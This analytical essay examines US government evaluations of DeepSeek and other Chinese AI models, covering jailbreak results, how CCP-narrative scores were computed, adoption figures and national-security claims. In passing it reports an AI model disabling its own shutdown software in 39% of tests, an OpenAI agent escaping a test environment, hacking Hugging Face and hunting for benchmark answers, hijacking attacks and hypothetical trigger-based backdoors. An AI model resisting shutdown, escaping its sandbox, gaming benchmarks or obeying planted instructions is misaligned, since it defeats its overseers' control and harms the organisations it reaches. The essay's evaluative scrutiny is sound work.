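A model that refuses plain requests may still comply when jailbroken. V4 Pro refused every plain request in FAR.AI's test, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but complied with nearly all of them under each of three jailbreaks. One jailbreak was already public and dated from the previous model, so DeepSeek had apparently not fixed a known weakness. Struppek and colleagues also used DeepSeek's own API, which CAISI had avoided. Any filters the company ran there in May 2026 did not stop these attacks.

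*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) seems to contradict this. V4 Pro gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without them, while gpt-oss-120b's rate of unsafe answers rose by 3.3 percentage points. But these results are averages over a set of attacks, and clumsy attacks may alert a model to the danger. An attacker needs only one that works, so FAR.AI's result is the better guide to what a determined person could do.

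CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported only on its capability and cost. It tested safeguards again in July, when it compared GLM-5.2 with other models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with the best public jailbreak, and CAISI judged it potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than those models but many more than the American ones. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, without stating a malicious purpose, and it refused none of them.

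That split helps explain why others said GLM-5.2 had hardly any safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Someone who leaves out the malicious purpose may not need a jailbreak. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the same weakness. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks.

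DeepSeek's late-2026 models did better than their predecessors in two Chinese assessments. The Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on V4.1 Flash-1017, released on 17 October, and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several of them, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). These tests measured how the model behaves as an agent, such as whether it lets people switch it off, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks. After a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

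Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found DeepSeek's August update to V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version. Jailbreaks adapted to the updated model still lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Adding external guardrails improved its robustness to these attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. DeepSeek commissioned the study, but agreed the fee in advance and had no say over the findings.

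## Chinese Communist Party narratives: what was counted

The complaint about DeepSeek's models on Chinese politics is that they refuse or evade questions, or give Beijing's version. NIST reported that they "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the US reference models, and in the same press release it warned of "censorship". These are different faults, because a chatbot that won't discuss the killings in Beijing in June 1989 is censored but repeats no narrative, while one that defends the crackdown at length repeats a narrative without refusing to answer.

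### Four behaviours and one score

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a study of ways to get concealed knowledge out of a model, reports that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax frequently refuse sensitive questions, state falsehoods or leave out key facts. A model can also take the Chinese government's side on a question that facts alone don't settle, such as whether Taiwan ought to be part of China. The table gives invented answers to a question about June 1989.

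| Behaviour | Invented answer | Effect on CAISI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | "I can't discuss this topic." | None |
| Leaving facts out | Students called for reform that spring, and the protests ended in June. | None, unless the rest matches a listed narrative |
| Stating a falsehood | Nobody died. | Raises it, if the claim is on CAISI's list |
| Taking the government's side | The government was right to restore order. | Raises it, if the claim is on CAISI's list |

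The last column follows from the definition of the *CCP alignment score* in CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI lists CCP talking points for each question and scores an answer by the percentage it agrees with, so an answer that agrees with one of four listed points scores 25%. The model's score is the mean over all the questions.

On this definition a refusal scores zero, so a model that refused every question would get the best possible score despite being completely censored. CAISI nevertheless plots the scores as "censorship" results and calls a model with a high score "highly censored". This labelling may favour DeepSeek. For its investigation *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders gave three Chinese chatbots more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, and DeepSeek's refused most often.

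NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, counts evasive answers as failures, while CAISI gives them no weight. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, on false claims that Beijing promotes. The Decoder reports that the audit used ten claims from Chinese state-affiliated media, and that the chatbots answered wrongly or dodged the question 60% of the time in English and 66.67% in Mandarin. Because of the difference in counting, a 60% fail rate and an alignment score of 12% could describe the same model. NewsGuard's figures also can't confirm the fourfold ratio, because that requires a comparison with American models.

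### The questions and the grading

CAISI's test is a set of 190 open questions. A commenter in the forum thread *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives its name as "ccp-narrative-bench" and says "it is exactly what you expect it to be". NIST's press release does not name the people who wrote the questions or chose the narratives.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a comparable set of 30 prompts, including "Does Taiwan exist as a sovereign nation?" and a neutral request to explain the events at Tiananmen Square. Open questions like these suit the purpose better than multiple choice because they show whether the model brings up the official line without first seeing it in a list of options.

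Open answers are harder to grade. If CAISI ran all seven models in English and Chinese, it had 2,660 answers to check, each against several talking points. It probably used a language model for this, as it did to grade jailbreak answers in 2026. The grader, human or not, has to distinguish between reporting a talking point and agreeing with it. For example, an answer that describes the camps in Xinjiang as vocational training centres repeats a talking point, but one that attributes this description to Beijing and then gives the evidence against it does not.

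Many answers fall in between, and the grader's rule for them can change the score a lot. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), an audit of models that describe images, uses a strict rule: its graders mark a fluent, "balanced" answer as state-aligned if it presents the official narrative as fact, even when the answer also contains facts that are accurate. A more lenient grader would pass many of the same answers. But the audit also labels every answer on six dimensions and distinguishes a missing subject or missing context from fabrication, so readers can see which fault a model has.

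*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed* scores answers against more than 1,500 established facts, which catches omissions that CAISI's method mostly misses. But its 90 test questions come from the 100, out of an initial 960, that models had answered least accurately, so its failure rates don't show how often a model misleads on Chinese politics in general. The same limit applies to any list of questions written to provoke propaganda, including CAISI's.

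### What "four times as many" means

NIST's press release gives the ratio but not the rates used to calculate it. Ticong reports that CAISI measured rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1, compared with 2 to 3% for the US models. The ratios and gaps below come from those figures.

| Language | V3.1 | US models | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 2–3% | 1.7–2.5 | 2–3 |
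| Chinese | 12% | 2–3% | 4–6 | 9–10 |

The fourfold figure is too high for someone using V3.1 in English. In that language, the model agreed with about one in 20 of the listed talking points, roughly twice the rate for the American models. It agreed with about one in eight in Chinese.

NIST's ratio covers all three DeepSeek models. If it compares plain averages over the models and both languages, and the American average was 2.5%, DeepSeek's average would be 10%. V3.1 averaged 8.5%, so R1 and R1-0528 would have averaged about 11%. This higher rate fits CAISI's later description of R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

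Chance might explain the English gap. With 190 questions, the standard error is at most about 1.6 points on a score of 5% and 1.1 points on a score of 2.5%. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the 2.5-point difference is up to 1.9 points. The true error is probably smaller because every model answered the same questions, but the English result for V3.1 alone is weak evidence. The Chinese gap is more than three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

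Ticong describes the percentages as shares of responses, but under CAISI's definition they are average shares of the talking points listed for each question. If every question had four listed points and every slanted answer repeated exactly one, a score of 12% would mean that 48% of answers were slanted. If every slanted answer repeated all four, the same score would mean that only 12% were. The share of answers that contain at least one narrative is therefore at least as high as the score.

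### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI ran the test again in November 2025 on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was modestly more capable than V3.1. This time it used four languages and plotted Kimi's scores beside those of GPT-5, R1, R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Kimi's responses agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as R1-0528's.

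CAISI expanded its lists of questions and narratives after September and warned that the new scores are "not directly comparable" with the old ones, so Kimi's 26% and V3.1's earlier 12% do not show that Kimi is twice as slanted. If the additions covered subjects on which Chinese developers are strictest, a model could score higher without having changed. Kimi and R1-0528 can fairly be compared because CAISI scored both on the expanded set.

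Outside evidence supports the finding that R1-0528 is unusually restricted. China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media, cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released by June 2025. Asked about sensitive subjects, the model repeatedly gave template answers in the language of state media. The version that CAISI chose as DeepSeek's "most secure" model, and that best resisted hijacking, was therefore also the one that most reliably gave users official phrasing.

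CAISI has not continued this testing for DeepSeek's newer models. Its May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro contains no results on Party narratives, and neither does its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2.

### A filter on the service, or a slant in the model

When the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek's own chatbot about Tiananmen in Chinese and English, it began to answer, stopped, and replaced the text with "Let's talk about something else." A separate filtering program was probably checking the answer as it appeared and withdrew it, since a model that could not discuss the subject would probably not have started to answer.

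According to Taiwan News, a report on DeepSeek by the House Select Committee on China described the same two levels of control: automatic filtering, which deletes responses, and biases built into the model. The filter doesn't affect downloaded weights, which CAISI tested, so CAISI's scores measure only the biases.

Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes a user who ran DeepSeek locally and found that the model changed the subject and repeated propaganda lines. One user's screenshots are weak evidence, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares the internal activity of two models to find patterns, called *features*, that one has and the other lacks. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model and another in Alibaba's Qwen3. The DeepSeek feature is in the downloaded weights, so nothing on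 DeepSeek's servers could have produced it. To test whether the feature affects a model's answers, the researchers strengthened or weakened it in 17 steps and had an Anthropic model rate the answers for government alignment and censorship.

The distinction may also explain why Reporters Without Borders and CAISI disagree about whether the language of a question matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* found almost the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. In CAISI's tests, V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking both did much better in English than in Chinese. Reporters Without Borders tested chatbots and counted refusals, so a service filter that blocks a topic in every language would make its results similar across languages without affecting CAISI's.

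A company can't remove the slant by renting an American server, and it is less clear whether further training removes it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove what it calls information guidance, the party's policy of steering public opinion rather than merely blocking content. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a more hopeful case, in which one of DeepSeek's open models claimed there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed. A model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Distilled models don't always lose the slant, so a developer would need to test its own version.

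### Were American models tested for American narratives?

Hartford complains, correctly, that NIST "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias". CAISI's results therefore can't show whether GPT-5 is more neutral than V3.1 overall or just has a different slant. CAISI could have asked all seven models, in both languages, about a topic such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and checked their answers for misleading claims that American officials made about Iraqi weapons.

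NIST claimed only that DeepSeek's models repeat CCP narratives more often than American models do, and an American bias in the American models would not make that false. The design was one-sided because the White House had asked CAISI to look for malign *foreign* influence.

Some independent research has the same imbalance. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. The questions are drawn from Chinese-language news in eleven subject areas, with names, dates and places removed so that a model has to reason about the issue instead of reacting to a sensitive word. This is a better design than asking about Tiananmen directly. But the study rates answers only for Chinese state propaganda and hostility to the United States, both of which one would expect from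 a Chinese model, so it would not record a pro-American slant.

### Who decides what is misleading?

The US government judged a rival government's claims by its own standard, "inaccurate and misleading." How much this matters depends on the claim. A grader in any country can check the record on whether soldiers killed protesters in 1989 or whether the camps in Xinjiang existed. Whether Taiwan is part of China is partly a factual question about who governs the island and partly a dispute about sovereignty. A private company's standard has the same problem, since Lin and Sadeghi list the assertion that "Taiwan is a part of China" among the falsehoods in their audit.

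A test could deal with this by scoring factual claims separately from political ones, which NIST's single ratio does not do. If V3.1's 12% consisted mostly of denials of documented events, the result would be damning by anyone's standard, but if most of it was Beijing's position on Taiwan, critics could reasonably call it a measure of disagreement with Washington. Hartford's objection to private benchmarks is strongest here, because outsiders need to see the questions and the listed narratives to judge the score.

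### The influence of Chinese text

Hartford's other explanation is that "a model trained on Chinese data reflects Chinese perspectives", which he finds neither surprising nor a security flaw. There is good evidence that training data can have this effect. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune on a *Nature* study that found Chinese state-controlled media get into AI training data and can influence answers about China. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

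Newer models show the same pattern. *Model Audit* put politically sensitive questions to models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in English and Chinese, then had a judge pick the answer in each pair that was more favourable to its subject. For every commercial model tested, the answer in Chinese was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions. The method records only which answer is more favourable, not by how much, so it can't show that the American models repeat falsehoods or that they are as slanted as DeepSeek's.

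Some of V3.1's rise from 5% in English to 12% in Chinese therefore probably comes from its training text, and an American model trained on the same text would show some of it too. The gap between V3.1 and the American models in Chinese is harder to explain this way. If Ticong's 2 to 3% covers both languages, American models that had also been trained on Chinese state media still gave answers that agreed with few of the talking points.

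CAISI found R1-0528 more censored than R1, which is only four months older. The stock of Chinese writing changed little between January and May 2025, so choices DeepSeek made in later training are a likelier cause of the difference. Chinese law gave the company a reason to make those choices. As Taiwan News summarises it, the law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and support the "correct political direction". Hartford himself notes that DeepSeek is subject to Chinese censorship laws, so by his own account the slant is partly a legal requirement and not just a by-product of the data.

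### Questions that aren't about China

CAISI asked only about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which someone using a model for other work might never raise. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, tested in 2026 whether the slant extends beyond those subjects by asking Chinese models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, about one in three of Kimi's answers and one in four of DeepSeek's switched to CCP messaging, regardless of the other country's political system or relations with Beijing. Sometimes the answers left out the country in question and repeated China's official position. Significant CCP framing appeared in 24% of cases in English and much more often in other languages.

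These rates are far above the 5% that Ticong gives for V3.1 in English, though CEIAS used different questions and counted whole answers rather than talking points. If the rates are accurate, CAISI's test missed much of what users would encounter, because it included no questions about Hungary or Kenya.

CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service also tested DeepSeek, on Estonian security, and concluded that it "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers". An intelligence service has its own interest in warning about China, as does the US Commerce Department. The Estonian description covers both omission and false framing, while CAISI's score would count only the framing.

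## From measured weaknesses to a claim of national-security risk

CAISI measured how seven models behaved in tests. The US government then told the public what those results meant for the country, and strengthened its claim each time it repeated it.

### How the wording escalated

| Text | Where the danger lies | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's report | "The expanding use of these models" | "May pose a risk" |
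| NIST's press release | "Shortcomings related to security and censorship" | "May pose a risk", then "these risks" |
| Lutnick's statement | "Relying on foreign AI" | "Dangerous and shortsighted" |

The warning about national security originated in CAISI's own report, as quoted by Daily Security Review, rather than with the press office or a politician. CAISI also named application developers and consumers in the warning. It qualified the warning with "may" and limited it to the models it had discussed.

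In its press release, NIST wrote that the weaknesses "may" pose risks, but it dropped that qualification in the next sentence, which begins "Despite these risks". It also wrote that DeepSeek's models "echoed" Chinese Communist Party narratives, but used "advance" in the heading above, which suggests a purpose that a count of matching answers can't reveal.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI "is dangerous and shortsighted". He presented the possible risk as certain and widened the claim from DeepSeek to "foreign AI", which also covers French and Emirati models that CAISI had not tested.

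Lutnick used the word "adversary," and NIST also uses it when describing CAISI's tasks. The label comes from foreign policy rather than test results, so it would have applied to DeepSeek's models even if they had scored perfectly.

Lutnick also treated poor performance as part of the danger. He said that American AI "dominates", that DeepSeek trails, and that this weakness "isn't just technical". That is an odd basis for a security warning, because buyers can find out that a model solves fewer tasks and switch to another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that is worried about Chinese AI, argues for judging the risk by what Chinese systems can do as well as by how far behind they are. By that standard, DeepSeek's lag in hacking is mildly reassuring, because a weaker model is less useful to Chinese state hackers.

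CAISI published similar measurements in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. It called the model's safeguards and security "mixed" but drew no conclusion about national security.

### The argument and its missing premise

Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies gave Axios the case in one line: attackers can subvert Chinese models more easily, the models repeat Party narratives more often, and they "are spreading fast". Set out as premises, and limited to DeepSeek, the argument is:

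1. DeepSeek's models are easier to subvert than American ones, and they repeat Chinese state narratives.
2. Their use is growing fast.
3. Therefore, relying on them endangers developers, consumers and US national security.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that people use the models in places where these weaknesses do damage. Without that premise, a model can be easy to hijack and very popular without harming anyone, if most people use it offline to tidy up their own notes. For the claim about national security, some of the places where the weaknesses do damage must matter to the nation, such as a ministry, a defence contractor or a power company.

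The premise about subversion and narratives is true, within limits, of the models CAISI tested. Hijacking and jailbreak attacks succeeded far more often against R1-0528 than against GPT-5 and Opus 4. But gpt-oss, an American model, shared much of R1-0528's weakness to hijacking, and V3.1's political slant was small in English. Kaushik's wording is too broad, since no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

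### What the adoption figures count

NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Ticong puts the rise at more than 1,000%. The press release gives no download counts, and without them the percentage can mislead. According to a press account reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, CAISI found that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models had risen by only 135%. Despite this slower growth, Qwen became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face that September, according to a Stanford study reported by The Decoder.

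The difference between size and growth also explains how NIST could say in the same release that DeepSeek lagged in adoption and that it had driven a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models. To use invented figures, a model whose downloads rise from one million to 11 million has grown by 1,000% but is still far behind a rival with 25 million.

CAISI's later figures fit this pattern. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST put that model's first-month downloads at 10% of R1's and less than 5% of gpt-oss's, which means that gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1. DeepSeek was ahead on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to companies hosting the models. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison, presumably gpt-oss. Downloads and OpenRouter queries both miss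 most use of ChatGPT and Claude, because customers don't download those models' weights and can buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A download count measures file transfers. One company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test system may download the same files every night. The count doesn't show who downloaded the model, which country they were in, or whether they ever ran it.

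The downloads also don't necessarily show that people were using the models CAISI tested. DeepSeek also published small models, which CAISI did not include in its comparison. DeepSeek made these by training other developers' models on R1's answers, and people often call them R1 too. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so the small versions may account for a large share of the downloads.

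Better figures are scarce because people can run open models on any suitable hardware, so no central source has complete data on their use, according to Stanford HAI. This is a reason to doubt sweeping estimates. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, writes that Chinese models went from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. That figure can only be an extrapolation from the part of the market that someone can observe. He also reports more than 700 million downloads for Qwen, while CEPA cites 9.5 million for October and November 2025. At CEPA's rate, 700 million downloads would take about twelve years, so the two counts almost certainly cover different things.

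Counts of *derivative models*, which developers make by modifying an existing model and publishing the result, are better evidence of serious use because somebody had to do some work:

- Daily Security Review reports CAISI's finding that, by some measures, modified Chinese models outnumbered those from the major US providers combined.
- The Decoder gives Chinese developers 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American ones, and a much larger figure, 63%, for derivative models.
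- Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone.

One Qwen derivative is a Brazilian platform for legal research, according to CEPA, so these models do reach working products.

Chinese open models were clearly spreading fast. But much of the evidence for this is about Qwen, which is made by a different company from DeepSeek, and CAISI had measured the weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. To connect that growth to those weaknesses, CAISI would have had to test Qwen for hijacking and jailbreaks as well.

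### Three ways to use DeepSeek

The missing premise is about where people use the models, and it depends partly on how they access them. Hartford distinguishes between DeepSeek's own service, a private copy and a third-party host, which each carry different risks.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app or API | Weights on one's own machines | Weights at a third-party host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts go to servers in China | Yes | No | Depends on the host |
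| DeepSeek can change or withdraw the service | Yes | No | No, but the host can |
| Hijacking and jailbreaks | Likely, but CAISI did not test the service | Yes, as CAISI measured | Yes, unless the host's filters stop them |
| Slanted answers | Yes, and a filter also deletes some | Yes | Usually |

The "usually" in the last row comes from a comparison of two versions of R1. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models. R1's answers differed from those of a mostly Western group of models in all ten categories, but the answers from the version hosted on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, did not. On 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, neither version stood out. A customer therefore can't assume that a hosted model has the same slant as the downloaded one, or that every host has removed it.

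Hartford accuses NIST of deliberately blurring the three cases. His evidence is that it "counts local downloads while warning about 'national security risks'". But NIST was consistent on this point, because CAISI tested downloaded weights and NIST's headline adoption figure is a count of weight downloads. NIST also did not claim in the release that a downloaded model sends data to China.

Hartford's criticism of the wording is stronger. NIST warned "consumers", most of whom would use DeepSeek through its app, which CAISI did not test. Lutnick's phrase "relying on foreign AI" covers all three cases. NIST did not explain in the release that a company running the weights itself avoids the risk of sending its data to China but not the risk of hijacking. A reader who already associated DeepSeek with Chinese data collection could easily have taken the test results as confirmation. But careless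 drafting would have had the same effect, and Hartford offers no evidence that NIST intended this.

### Backdoors and stolen data

Hartford also points out that CAISI presented no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or data theft. None of the findings in NIST's release concerns any of these. He invites sceptics to run the weights at home with a network monitor and see that no data leaves the machine.

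His test is a good answer to the fear that the weights send data back to DeepSeek, since only the software that runs them can open a connection. But an agent includes such software. If a company gives a DeepSeek agent an email account, an attacker who hijacks the agent can make it email out the company's files, wherever the weights are stored.

The network test also can't rule out a *backdoor* in a model's behaviour. A developer could train a model to work normally until a particular phrase appears and then to write code with a hidden flaw. This would produce no unusual traffic, and nobody could find it by reading the model's billions of parameters. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the office's current page, lists "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" among the things the office should assess in adversaries' systems.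 The results NIST announced in 2025 came from tests of ability, hijacking, jailbreaks and narratives, which are poorly suited to finding a secret trigger. These tests found no backdoor, which is weak evidence that none exists and doesn't support the claim that one does.

The case for a security risk doesn't depend on a backdoor, because a criminal can hijack an agent without DeepSeek's help. CNAS argues more broadly that widespread use of Chinese AI creates dependence, carries Party ideology and security flaws into other systems, and gives Chinese intelligence more to attack, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". CAISI's results are evidence about the flaws and the ideology, but not about dependence. Dependence is also a weaker concern for downloaded weights because DeepSeek can't take them back, although users would still look to the company for newer versions.

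### Code that got worse when the prompt mentioned Tibet

Two months after CAISI's report, the security company CrowdStrike found a weakness that can appear without an attacker. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the company's tests of the full R1, which it ran from the raw weights. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of a line saying whom the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It sent each combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code for security flaws. In a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

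R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when nothing was added to the instructions. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43% in relative terms, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, often after drafting a full plan in its reasoning.

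The Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the line produced 250 answers, so the eight-point gap is only a little over twice its standard error if the baseline also rests on 250. Among 120 such comparisons, chance would produce a few gaps of that size. But we wouldn't expect chance gaps to fall on Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, so this pattern is better evidence of a real effect than the Tibet figure alone.

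CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. It adds that other developers' models may have their own triggers. FDD's policy brief on the same study, *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), suggests in its title that the effect may be intentional. Lutnick had similarly made a stronger claim than CAISI's "may". Lawfare drew a more modest conclusion from the study, that users who don't mention Tibet or other politically sensitive topics should be fine.

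CrowdStrike's study strengthens the argument in one respect, by showing that political slant can affect security. CAISI had treated the two as separate subjects. A Uyghur organisation could get an insecure website without anyone attacking it. But most American companies would never use such a prompt, so the finding has little relevance to them.

Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) tested a case closer to national security, in which a programmer works for the US government. The contractor asked four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to build an administration console, once for an unspecified user and once for a US agency. When the user was the agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and by no more than 20% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, didn't change for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Claude. Help Net Security's *The security questions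 around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi had the lowest score of all five models, including Claude.

Booz Allen found no backdoors and had no proof of intent, but it recommends that the government and operators of critical infrastructure block Chinese models by default. Its own results don't fit a rule based on country well, because the model that wrote the safest code in the test was Chinese. The company also sells AI testing. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that every Chinese model refused the tasks directed against China "in all cases" and accepted matching tasks directed against Russia, but the main report puts V4 Pro's average refusal rate on the China-related tasks at 8%.

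### When Hugging Face needed a Chinese model

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of the American company Hugging Face. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent was a combination of its own models, which had escaped from a closed test environment and searched for the answers to a hacking benchmark.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first sent this material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead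 of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

This is a counterexample to Lutnick's general claim, because an American company relied on foreign AI to defend itself in an emergency that American models had caused. A week earlier, CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an attack and had reported this as a gap in the model's safeguards, but the same trait helped the company. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived the company of this defence. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but he wants officials to judge models by their uses rather than by their country of origin.

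The case doesn't show that DeepSeek's models are safe. Attack logs are full of text that an attacker wrote, so an agent that reads them is exposed to hijacking. GLM-5.2 had resisted every public hijacking attack in CAISI's tests, while R1-0528 had followed planted instructions in nearly half its runs. R1-0528 would therefore have been a much riskier choice. The case also doesn't show that only a Chinese model would have worked. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, and it does not report trying an American one such as gpt-oss.

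Some people drew a larger lesson than Hugging Face did, including its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that such models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". The company was more careful in its own disclosure. It advised defenders to vet, before an emergency, a model they can run themselves, and said the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

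### Which version of the argument holds

The evidence of risk is strongest for developers. In 2025, a company took a much greater risk with R1-0528 than with GPT-5 or Opus 4 if it gave an agent built on the model access to its email and let it read messages from strangers, or if it offered the model to the public without adding its own filter. For these uses, CAISI could have stated the risk without the word "may". But the risk came from the model's weak resistance to attack, and switching to gpt-oss would have reduced it much less than switching to a closed American model.

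The evaluation gives weaker support for the claim of risk to consumers. Someone who asks V3.1 about Chinese politics in Chinese is more likely to get the Chinese Communist Party's version than someone who asks an American model. But most consumers use DeepSeek through an app that CAISI didn't test, and CAISI's findings don't include the best-known worry about that app, which is that it sends their data to China.

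CAISI says that expanding use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to national security. Growth could turn many small risks into a large one, because an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on others, and each new user gives the attacker another target. Whether this endangers the country depends on who those users are and what they let the model do. Downloads and OpenRouter queries don't show either, and by 2026 the US military and some agencies had already barred Chinese models from their systems, according to Booz Allen. CAISI's claim is therefore reasonable as a hypothesis and as grounds for checking where the models are in use.

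Lutnick's version has no such support. It would require evidence about foreign models in general and every way of using them, but CAISI tested only the downloaded weights of three models from one company.

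## How the report was received and used

The first people to welcome CAISI's report already wanted DeepSeek off government computers. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped it would "encourage more bipartisan support" for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Axios, which quoted him that week, wrote that the report could help "China hawks in Congress" who were trying to pass such a ban. The consultant Divyansh Kaushik said the problem was "like Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment Congress had paid to remove from American networks.

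News outlets led with different findings. Axios opened with the national security risk, while MeriTalk, which covers government technology, opened with the news that the United States was "outperforming China". Tom's Hardware put Lutnick's claim that American AI "dominates" in its headline, and Ticong's headline was about how easy DeepSeek's models were to hack.

MeriTalk also noted that CAISI had not tested Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. All the American models CAISI tested came from OpenAI and Anthropic, a fact obscured by coverage that used the phrase "US models". The choice of models mattered at least for the security comparison, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which CAISI also left out, was easier to hijack than V3.1 in Gray Swan's contest.

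### Hartford's case against the report

Eric Hartford made the fullest attack, calling the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He argued that DeepSeek had built nearly the best models in the world for far less money than its American rivals, then given away the weights and explained its methods, which threatened companies that sell access to closed models at high prices. In his account, the White House ordered an evaluation, CAISI chose comparisons that made DeepSeek look bad, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to promote American AI. Hartford concluded that the report was industrial policy. He saw nothing inherently wrong with a government promoting its own industry, but wanted it to "call it what it is".

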